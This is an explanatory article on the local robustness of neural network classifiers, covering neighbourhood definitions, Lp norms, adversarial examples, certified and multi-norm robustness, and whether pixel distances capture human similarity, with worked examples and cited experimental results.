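# Local robustness of neural network classifiers: neighbourhoods, distance metrics and equivalent responses

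## What local robustness says about a classifier

A classifier is locally robust at an input if its response stays the same for every other input close enough to that one. Researchers study this property mostly in neural networks that classify images, because work in 2013 showed that alterations people could hardly see changed such networks' answers. "The same", "every" and "close enough" each have several exact meanings, and a network can be robust under one meaning but not another.

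### Classifiers, scores and predicted classes

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The usual small example uses MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each pixel's brightness is a number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so an image is a vector of 784 numbers, or a point in a 784-dimensional space called the input space. Most points in this space look like static to a person, but a digit classifier assigns a digit to those as well.

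A neural network classifier computes a real-valued score, called a logit, for each class, so a classifier for MNIST computes ten. If f_i(x) is the logit of class i for the input x, the predicted class is argmax f(x), the index i at which f_i(x) is largest. The last step of a classification network is usually a softmax, a function that rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and so can be read as probabilities (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, *When to Trust AI*, 2023). The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the predicted class.

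Two classes can also tie for the highest score. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, assign an input to a class only if that class scores strictly higher than every other, while the definition of robustness in Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, allows ties. The difference matters only on the decision boundary, the inputs at which the predicted class switches.

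### How adversarial examples led to the definition

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the assumption that a network with high accuracy on test images also correctly classifies images very close to them. Under this assumption, for a small enough radius ε, an image x + r with ‖r‖ < ε should get a high probability of the correct class, since a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the change r of smallest Euclidean length such that the network labelled x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a numerical optimiser to approximate it.

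"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search that found adversarial examples, pictures that are hard to tell from the original but that the network gets wrong, for every network and image tested. Random changes of the same size did far less. One MNIST network, with a test error of 1.64%, misclassified all of its training images after directed changes that averaged 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square). Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused it no errors. Testing that network with noise would have revealed no problem, which is a good reason to define local robustness over every nearby input instead of a typical one.

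A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tied the size of the change to the precision of the data. Digital images often have 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. It makes no sense for a classifier to react to differences that the sensor or file format would discard. Goodfellow et al. therefore expected a classifier to assign the same class to x and x + η whenever every pixel changes by less than ε (‖η‖∞ < ε), where ε is small enough to be discarded in this way.

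Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why networks fail this test. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score rises by 0.784. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains roughly 150,000 numbers, so its score rises by about 150, even though each number still changes by only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to behave the same way, and they used this idea to design a fast attack. It computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the image. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4%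 of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on such images reduced the error rate under this attack to 17.9%.

These figures are from 2014, but the problem is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues the search for an explanation. Accuracy is also still a poor guide to what happens around an input. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, and stopped training each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. For each network, they ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, on the first 100 test images. At ε = 0.007 the proofs succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation across networks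 of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for accuracy. The verifier had five minutes per image, so some of its failures may be timeouts and not real adversarial examples. Even so, a network's accuracy of 99.4% is very weak evidence of how many images have a provably safe neighbourhood.

### The definition

Let N(x) be the neighbourhood of x: the set of inputs, x itself among them, over which the response has to be stable. A classifier is locally robust at x if

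> for every x′ in N(x), the response to x′ is equivalent to the response to x.

An adversarial example is any x′ in N(x) for which this equivalence fails, and one is enough to refute the claim of local robustness. Huang and colleagues keep the name for historical reasons but point out that it covers any such mismatch, whether or not an adversary caused it.

Published definitions of local robustness differ more in form than in substance. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) expresses the equivalence as a condition on the network, x and x′ that must hold for every x′ in the neighbourhood, but does not specify the condition. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness in terms of attacks. An attack succeeds if it finds an input that is admissible, is close to x under some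 measure of distance, and changes the network's behaviour in a stated way. The network is robust at x if no input meets all three constraints. Dreossi and colleagues separated the constraints because they saw no consensus in the literature on how to define robustness to attacks. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) requires the outputs to agree only after an abstraction, such as reducing them to their signs.

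One special case is so common that many papers simply call it local robustness:

> for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x).

Here ‖·‖p is an Lp norm, one of a family of standard measures for the size of a change, and the neighbourhood is the ball of radius ε around x. Le and Cao use the L∞ norm, which lets each pixel change by up to ε independently of the others. For images, x′ must usually also be a valid image. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing requirements for networks, states this condition explicitly. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02, however large ε is.

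Even a small ball contains too many images to test one by one. If each of the 784 pixels of a digit image can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there are up to 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. Showing that the network is robust throughout the ball therefore requires a mathematical argument that covers all of them at once.

The property is local because the input x is fixed. *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha et al., 2023) remarks that ideally one would prove that the network withstands the allowed changes at every valid input, which is a form of global robustness. In practice, most work has addressed only the local property.

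### A classifier on a line

Suppose a classifier takes a single number between 0 and 1 and labels it "low" if it is below 0.7 and "high" otherwise. It labels the input 0.5 "low". The neighbourhood of 0.5 with radius ε is the interval from 0.5 − ε to 0.5 + ε.

With ε = 0.1, the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and every number in it is labelled "low", so the classifier is robust at 0.5. With ε = 0.25, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75 and contains 0.72, which is labelled "high" and is therefore an adversarial example. The classifier is robust at 0.5 exactly when the radius is below 0.2. At a radius of 0.2, the interval includes its end point 0.7, which this classifier labels "high", so robustness fails. It would hold at that radius if the classifier labelled 0.7 "low".

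The classifier's robustness radius at the input 0.5 is 0.2, the distance from that input to the nearest input with a different label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this the maximal safe radius. It depends on the input as well as the classifier. The same classifier has a robustness radius of 0.01 at 0.69 and 0.6 at 0.1.

Anderson and colleagues give an example that is nearly as simple but uses an actual neural network. It has one input x, two hidden units h₁ = max(x − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(2x + 1, 0), and two scores:

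> score of class 0: 2h₁ + h₂ + 1
>
> score of class 1: −h₁ + h₂ + 2

When x is at most 1, h₁ is zero and class 1 leads by exactly one point, so the network is robust on the interval from −1 to 1. It is not robust on the interval from −1 to 2, because at x = 2 the scores are 8 and 6 and class 0 wins. Above 1 the scores are 4x and x + 4, which are equal at x = 4/3, so the robustness radius at the input 0 is 4/3. The boundary of a network with 784 inputs and thousands of hidden units is made of similar pieces, but there are far too many to work out by hand.

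### Five choices that the definition leaves open

According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), talk of robustness makes sense only once the original input and the range of allowed changes are fixed. The general definition has five places to fill in:

- The central input, because a classifier can tolerate a shift of 0.6 at one input and only 0.01 at another, as the threshold rule does.
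- The shape of the neighbourhood, because a ball lets every feature move a little, whereas the neighbourhood that Reshef and colleagues describe for fairness lets one sensitive feature, such as gender, take any value and holds the rest fixed.
- The radius, because in Le and Cao's experiment the average share of provably robust images fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008.
- The relation between outputs, because a network that reads a certain 7 as a 1 throughout the neighbourhood is perfectly consistent and always wrong.
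- The quantifier, because one bad input in a billion is a real weakness if an attacker can search for it and a negligible one if only chance disturbs the input, which is the kind of setting for which *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a probabilistic version.

The word "robust" alone doesn't specify the central inputs, the shape and radius of the neighbourhood, how the outputs must agree, or how many of the inputs in the neighbourhood must meet that condition. In Le and Cao's MNIST experiment, the central inputs are the first 100 test images, and each neighbourhood is an L∞ ball with a radius of 0.007 (among other values). Every input in the ball must get the same predicted class as the central image, and this is backed by proof. Changing any of these five conditions gives a different claim, which may have a different answer for the same network.

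Some choices in defining local robustness have no obviously right answer. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) follows the common convention of using the L∞ ball, but describes similarity as very hard to define formally. For example, it is unclear whether an image and a crop of it should count as similar, or whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should.

### The labelling oracle

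The special case above compares the classifier with itself. Comparing it with the truth requires the true label of every input in the neighbourhood, including altered images that appear in no dataset. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) assumes an idealised labelling oracle O, a function that gives the true label of any input. For inputs with no true label, such as static presented to a digit classifier, O returns a separate "garbage class".

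In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any deliberately made input x* on which the classifier and the oracle disagree, f(x*) ≠ O(x*), even if x* is not close to any other input. Tramèr and colleagues note that this definition has proved difficult to work with because it depends on O. Nobody can compute O, and a program that could would already be the perfect classifier. Researchers therefore switched to a substitute that needs no oracle. They start from a correctly classified input and look for a change of size at most ε that alters the prediction, assuming that no change of that size alters the true label. Goodfellow and colleagues already relied on this assumption when they described their training method as using a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". When an experiment needs the oracle itself, people have to stand in for it. Tramèr and colleagues showed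 altered digits to human labellers and counted the true label as changed only if more than 70% of them agreed on a new one.

The assumption can fail. Suppose the threshold classifier still switches from "low" to "high" at 0.7, but the true boundary is 0.6. At the input 0.5, the classifier is robust for a radius of 0.15, because it answers "low" for everything up to 0.65. But the numbers from 0.6 to 0.65 are truly high, so the classifier is wrong about them because its answer did not change. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in images. They changed only 20 pixels of an MNIST 3 to make people read it as a 5, and classifiers that were too insensitive to such changes still answered 3.

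## Measuring distance between inputs: the Lp norms

The usual definition of local robustness limits the change from x to x′ by requiring ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε. The value of p determines how the norm combines the changes to individual features into a single distance. One classifier can be more robust than another under L2 but less robust under L∞, even when both are linear and have only two inputs.

### Four ways to size a change

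Let δ = x′ − x be the change, with coordinates δ₁, …, δ_d, one for each pixel value or other feature. Four measures are in common use:

- L0 is the number of coordinates that change at all.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- L∞ is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate.

L1 and L2 belong to the family ‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), which is a norm for every p ≥ 1 and approaches L∞ as p grows. L0, the number of changed coordinates, is not a norm because it stays the same when every change doubles, whereas a norm must double.

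The table gives the size of three changes to an MNIST digit.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 pixels by 1 | 20 | 20 | 4.47 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.01 | 784 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The faint change to the whole image is the smallest of the three in L2 and L∞, but the largest in L0.

### The shape of each ball

With two features, the L2 ball around x is a disc, the L∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the L1 ball is a diamond with corners directly above, below, left and right of x. The L0 "ball" of radius 1 is a cross made up of the horizontal and vertical lines through x, which go on forever unless the features have a limited range.

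The corners show what kind of change each ball permits. At a corner of the L∞ ball, every coordinate has changed by the full ε, so this ball allows every pixel to change, but only slightly. At a corner of the L1 ball, only one coordinate has changed, by the full ε. The L0 ball limits how many pixels can change, but each of them can go from black to white.

L1 and L2 also allow intermediate cases. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An L1 limit of 12 allows 12 of these values to change from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 to shift by about 1/255, which is one step of an 8-bit image. L2 squares the changes, so it counts large changes to a few values more heavily than L1 does. Moving one value by 0.5 has the same L2 size as moving 2,500 values by 0.01 each.

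### Distance to a linear decision boundary

For a linear classifier, the robustness radius has an exact formula in every norm. The classifier computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where w is the vector of weights, and predicts a class from the sign of s(x). Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, so the input reaches the boundary, where the score is zero, when w·δ = −s(x).

Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can achieve:

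> |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖p · ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the dual norm of the norm with index p. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are dual to each other. Some change always achieves equality, so the distance from x to the boundary is

> |s(x)| / ‖w‖q.

The change that achieves equality depends on the norm. In L∞ it moves every coordinate by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of that coordinate's weight. In L2 it points along w, and in L1 it changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. Pixel values have a limited range, which can rule out some of these changes and make the true distance larger than the formula gives.

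Take classifier A with score x₁ + x₂ − 3 and classifier B with score 1.5x₁ − 2, where x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers. Their weights are (1, 1) and (1.5, 0), and both give the input (2, 2) a score of +1. The distances to their boundaries are:

| Classifier | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weights (1, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| B, weights (1.5, 0) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A is more robust in L1 and L2, but B is more robust in L∞, so the ranking depends on the norm. An L∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε at once. Both changes affect A, but only the change to x₁ affects B, because B ignores x₂. At a radius of 0.6 in L∞, B is locally robust at (2, 2) and A is not. At a radius of 0.68 in L2, the reverse is true.

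In a neural network, the gradient of the score replaces w, and the formula becomes an approximation that is accurate only near x. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the corresponding result for the training loss, which can rise within radius ε by approximately ε times the dual norm of its gradient. For L∞, the change that produces this increase is Goodfellow and colleagues' fast attack, so the attack is specific to that norm.

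### Sparse and spread-out attacks on real networks

L1 attacks often concentrate on a few pixels, as the linear formula suggests they should, but many of them don't need to. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single coordinate. They ran three L1 attacks on six combinations of network and dataset, none with robust training. In all 18 cases, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate, with a median of 97%. At these caps, the largest change to any coordinate typically fell by 80%. For one attack on a CIFAR-10 network, a cap of 16/255 lowered the success rate only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

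The attack has to apply the cap while it searches. Clipping a finished perturbation lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more than applying the cap during the search, because the attack could not make up for the lost change elsewhere in the input. Results were less uniform for networks trained to resist attacks, but for ordinary networks an L1 radius clearly covers many faint, widely spread changes as well as sparse ones.

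The exponent p can also take values other than 1, 2 and infinity. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tried values from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on nine network architectures and four image datasets. To make the perturbations comparable in effect, they chose ε for each combination so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its normal level. They then measured each perturbation's sparsity (how unequally it was distributed over the pixels) and smoothness (how gradually it varied across the image).

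Perturbations generally became smoother and less sparse as p increased, but not steadily. Both sparsity measures peaked near p = 1.3, while smoothness levelled off at about 1.4. The best compromise between sparsity and smoothness was at values of p between 1.3 and 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, and those for transformers were usually somewhat higher. Results close to p = 1 are harder to interpret. Duhme and colleagues had to use a different attack algorithm at exactly 1, and some of the abrupt change in the measurements between 1 and 1.01 comes from the algorithm rather than the norm.

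### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A proof of robustness often exists in only one norm. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for training provably robust networks, reports that practical methods with deterministic proofs concentrated on L∞. One reason is that the exact shape of an L2 ball is hard to track through a network's layers. Someone who cares about L2 changes may therefore want to convert an L∞ guarantee into an L2 one.

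For any change in d dimensions,

> ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖2 ≤ ‖δ‖1, ‖δ‖2 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞, and ‖δ‖1 ≤ √d · ‖δ‖2.

The L1, L2 and L∞ norms of a change to the input are equal when only one coordinate changes. When all d coordinates change by the same amount, the L1 norm is √d times the L2 norm, which is √d times the L∞ norm. If at most k coordinates change, each of these ratios is at most √k.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, and √3072 is about 55.4. A corner of the L∞ ball of radius 8/255, the usual radius for this dataset, is therefore at an L2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74 from the centre. But the largest L2 ball that fits inside this L∞ ball has a radius of only 8/255, or 0.031, because changing a single value by more than that gives a point outside the L∞ ball. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 contains an L∞ ball of radius 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255.

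A guarantee carries over only to a ball that lies entirely inside the original one. The table shows the largest such ball for three radii that researchers commonly use on CIFAR-10.

| Known guarantee | Guarantee in L∞ | Guarantee in L2 | Guarantee in L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1, radius 12 | 1.0/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

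Converting the L∞ guarantee to L2 gives a radius one sixteenth of the usual L2 radius of 0.5. Converting back to L∞ divides the radius by 55.4, leaving 0.14/255, which is less than one step between pixel values in an 8-bit image. The network is unchanged, so inputs near the corners of the original L∞ ball are still safe, but the converted guarantee no longer covers them.

Conversion can also rank two classifiers wrongly. In the two-feature example, dividing the L2 distances by √2 gives guaranteed L∞ radii of 0.5 for A and 0.471 for B. Both guarantees are valid, but they rank A as more robust even though B's true L∞ distance, 0.667, is larger than A's. A small converted radius is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is fragile in the new norm.

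Guarantees in two norms can together cover more inputs than either covers alone. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2021) considered a CIFAR-10 classifier that is robust in the L1 ball of radius 12 and the L∞ ball of radius 8/255. Neither ball contains the other, and an L1 ball would need a radius of at least 96.4 to contain this L∞ ball. The largest L2 ball inside their union has a radius of about 0.22, hardly larger than the largest L2 ball inside the L1 ball alone.

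For a linear classifier, the two guarantees together imply a much larger L2 radius. The boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on one side of it, every point on a line segment between them does too. By norm duality, the L1 and L∞ guarantees require |s(x)|/‖w‖∞ ≥ 12 and |s(x)|/‖w‖1 ≥ 8/255, respectively. Since ‖w‖2² is at most ‖w‖1 · ‖w‖∞, the L2 distance to the boundary is at least √(12 × 8/255), or about 0.61, which exceeds the usual L2 radius of 0.5. Croce and Hein proved the exact version of this result in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019).

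Networks are not linear, but an experiment suggests that they behave like linear classifiers here. Croce and Hein briefly trained copies of a network on L1 and L∞ attacks, with pairs of radii ranging from 6 (L1) and 16/255 (L∞) to 24 and 4/255. The linear argument gives almost the same L2 radius for every pair, while the union of the two balls guarantees radii from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks' measured L2 robustness was similar for all pairs, consistent with the linear argument. That argument is a useful rule of thumb for training, but it doesn't prove the robustness of any particular network.

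### Scaling, units and weighted norms

A radius also depends on the scale of the input values. The same L∞ ball has a radius of 8 if pixel values run from 0 to 255, and 8/255 if they run from 0 to 1. Many image classifiers also normalise their inputs by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the pixels becomes a change of 32/255 after normalisation. If someone instead applies ε = 8/255 to the normalised values, each pixel can move by only 2/255, and the classifier will look more robust because the allowed changes are four times smaller. To avoid this ambiguity, Shirian and colleagues state that all their limits and measurements refer to raw pixel values between 0 and 1.

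The number of coordinates also matters, except in L∞. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses reference L2 radii of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The ImageNet radius is six times as large, but the images have many more pixels. If the change is spread evenly, an L2 distance of 3.0 moves each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by about 2.0/255, while a distance of 0.5 moves each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3/255.

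Pixels share a unit, but other input features may not, and the Lp distance then depends on the units chosen. Suppose a lender's classifier uses age in years and income in thousands of euros, with weights 0.1 and 0.05, and gives an applicant a score of +1. The applicant's L∞ distance to the boundary is 1/(0.1 + 0.05) = 6.67, which means a simultaneous change of 6.67 years and €6,670. If the lender records income in euros instead, the weight becomes 0.00005 and the distance becomes almost exactly 10, which means a change of 10 years and €10. The lender's decisions stay the same, but the second neighbourhood allows almost no change in income.

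A weighted norm fixes this by dividing each change by a tolerance sᵢ before measuring it:

> ‖(δ₁/s₁, …, δ_d/s_d)‖p ≤ ε.

In L∞ this allows coordinate i to change by up to ε·sᵢ, so the ball becomes a box with sides of different lengths. In L2 it becomes an ellipsoid. With tolerances of one year and €1,000, the applicant's distance is 6.67 whether the lender records income in euros or in thousands, because the tolerance changes units along with the feature. Dividing a feature by its standard deviation implicitly chooses that as the tolerance.

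Each weight wᵢ in the distance formula is then multiplied by sᵢ, and the distance to the boundary becomes |s(x)| divided by the dual norm of these products. If the first feature in the two-feature example has a tolerance of 1 and the second has a tolerance of 0.1, A's L∞ distance rises from 0.5 to 1/1.1 = 0.909, while B's stays at 0.667. A is now more robust than B in L∞ as well. The tolerances have to come from knowledge of the application, because the formula is valid for any positive values.

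### Training against several norms at once

A network can learn to resist changes measured in one norm through adversarial training, which teaches it to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether one network could learn to resist several norms at once. They ran an attack in each norm on every training image. Their "max" method trained on whichever altered image had the highest loss, and their "avg" method trained on all of them.

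On MNIST they used radii of 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. The table shows accuracy under attack on 1,000 test images. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all three types of attack, a measure now widely known as union accuracy.

| Training | L∞ | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ attacks | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
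| L1 attacks | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 attacks | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All, "avg" | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All, "max" | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm, so a network that matched all three specialists could reach at most 71.8%. Tramèr and Boneh achieved 52.4%. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 4/255 in L∞ and about 7.8 in L1, they achieved 61.1%, which was closer to the maximum of 66.2%.

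Part of the MNIST failure came from the training method. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, and the networks learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold. This protects them against small L∞ changes. An L1 or L2 attack can still push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so gradients don't help an attack find these changes. The networks therefore seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks during training, but attacks that don't use gradients later broke them.

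Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict is unavoidable for some data. Their artificial dataset has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the class, and a large number d of weak features are each very weakly correlated with it, averaging +η in class +1 and −η in class −1. An L∞ change of 2η can make all the weak features look like those of the other class, but it barely changes the strong one. An L1 change of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but it is far too small to shift all the weak ones.

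After the L∞ attack, a +1 input has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. A −1 input looks the same after the L1 attack, because the attacker has reversed its strong feature. No classifier can label both correctly, so the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least 50%, which a classifier can achieve by always giving the same answer. The result doesn't show that photographs have this structure, and Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are much simpler than real data.

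Later work narrowed the gap but did not close it. Croce and Hein took a large CIFAR-10 network that classified 65.6% of images correctly under L∞ attacks but 8.1% under L1 attacks. They trained it for three more passes through the data, switching between L1 and L∞ attacks. Union accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while accuracy under L∞ attacks alone fell to 54.3%.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, and found that their worst-case robustness across several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points below their L∞ robustness. Networks trained against L∞ were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. Most published defences are of this type. Of the 30 robust networks that Scionis and colleagues evaluated, 22 had been trained against L∞ alone and only one against several norms.

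Progress on harder datasets is gradual. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised subnetworks and selects among them for each input. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its union accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ was 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 39.7% and 37.5%. Its accuracy was also higher in each norm separately and on unaltered images.

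Published union figures are not always comparable, because papers use different radii and definitions. *S2O* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results for two sets of radii. Both use 12 in L1, but the first uses 2/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, while the second uses 8/255 and 1.5. A network will usually score much higher on the first set. *Generalist++* (2025) defines "union robustness" as the average of the accuracies under L∞ and L2 attacks. By that definition, Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained MNIST network would score 51.2%, although it classified at most 11.3% of the images correctly under both attacks.

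## Distance and similarity: why the metric is the analyst's choice

The last section compared Lp norms with one another. None of that shows which norm, if any, picks out the inputs that a robustness claim ought to cover. The argument that somebody has to choose the metric has three steps:

1. The purpose of a local robustness claim is to cover the inputs that should get the same answer as x.
2. Neither the data nor the network determines which inputs those are.
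3. Any formal distance is therefore a stand-in for that set, and somebody has to select it.

An adversarial example counts as an error only under the first premise, that both inputs should get the same answer. If a 3 has been changed into an 8, the classifier should change its answer too. Measuring how steeply a function changes doesn't require this premise, but without it a sudden change can't be called a mistake.

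As for the second premise, a dataset labels a finite list of images but doesn't specify how far around each image its label applies. The network assigns a class to every input, but it is what we are testing, and it would pass every test if its own answers defined similarity. The everyday notion of similarity doesn't settle the matter either. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, point out that two images can count as similar because both contain the colour blue or because nobody can tell them apart.

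Researchers have often chosen a norm out of habit. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers for *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks with Lp norms on pixels. In a fifth of those 27, researchers assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception. In half, they used it because other papers did, and in the rest they gave no justification.

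One reply is that the application can determine the metric. When a camera rounds to 8 bits, for example, each pixel moves by at most half a grey level, so the neighbourhood is an L∞ ball of radius 1/510, and no theory of perception is needed to choose it. Knowing the attacker can also settle the choice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who streams a boxing match illegally and wants to get past a copyright filter. The viewers only need to follow the fight, so the attacker can crop the picture or film a television screen. A malware author can rewrite any code as long as the program still does its harm.

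This reply narrows the choice of metric but doesn't remove it. The camera determines the metric only for a claim about rounding, and someone has chosen to make that claim instead of one about cropping. The reply also applied to little of the research of the time. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that let the attacker move a given input within an Lp ball, but they could not find a real system whose attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original.

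### Similar images can be far apart

Let D be a distance and ε a threshold, and call x′ close to x if D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Closeness is necessary for similarity if every input similar to x is close to it. When it is not necessary, some similar inputs lie outside the ball of radius ε around x, and a proof of robustness in the ball does not cover them. Closeness is sufficient for similarity if every input close to x is similar to it. When it is not sufficient, robustness in the ball requires the classifier to give the same answer for inputs that should get different ones.

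Two images can be similar without being close in an Lp norm, because an Lp norm compares each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. For example, an image might consist of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternately black and white. Moving the pattern one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The new image shows the same stripes, but it is as far from the old one as an image can be in every Lp norm.

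Photographs behave in a similar way. Sharif and colleagues measured two 32 × 32 colour photographs, one of a dog and one of a horse, after slight rotations and shifts. People still see a dog and a horse, but a network labelled the altered pictures "cat" and "truck". Both were at least this far from their originals:

| Norm | Distance from the original | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 3,010 | 3,072 |
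| L2 | 15.83 | 55.43 |
| L∞ | 0.87 | 1 |

The L2 and L∞ distances are roughly 30 times the usual radii for images of this size. Using a larger ball would not solve this problem. An L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any photograph contains a plain grey square, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. Small rotations can instead form their own neighbourhood, with the angle as the radius.

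Gilmer and colleagues made the same point with a network that was then the best defence against L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST. They altered only background pixels more than two steps from any bright pixel. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. The altered images were so far from the originals that an Lp ball large enough to include them would also include images of other digits. A second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It needed no knowledge of the network and took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

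### Close images can look different

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people for three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, to test whether closeness is sufficient for similarity. Separate groups labelled different versions of the same pictures, because people can understand a direct question about similarity in many ways. If one group calls a picture a 4 and another calls the altered version a 9, the two pictures are not similar in the sense that matters for a classifier.

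Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes, in one of three conditions:

- unaltered test images
- adversarial examples intended to mislead a network but not people
- altered images intended to mislead both

The networks were among the most robust at the time. In the L0 study, an automatic attack produced the images for the second condition and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. For the third condition, a member of the team edited MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor and changed 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 out of 784. The other two studies used CIFAR-10 photographs and automatic attacks in both conditions, and limited the size of the change to 6 in the L2 study and 0.1 in the L∞ study.

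The table shows how often participants chose the correct label of the original image.

| Norm | Unaltered | Meant to mislead the network only | Meant to mislead both |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for the digits. After edits to about 4% of the pixels, participants gave the original label only 3% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong for every image. Their average confidence was 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for unaltered digits, so they weren't guessing. Changes of almost the same L0 size left the digits perfectly readable in one condition but turned them into different digits in the other, so the size of a change does not determine what people see.

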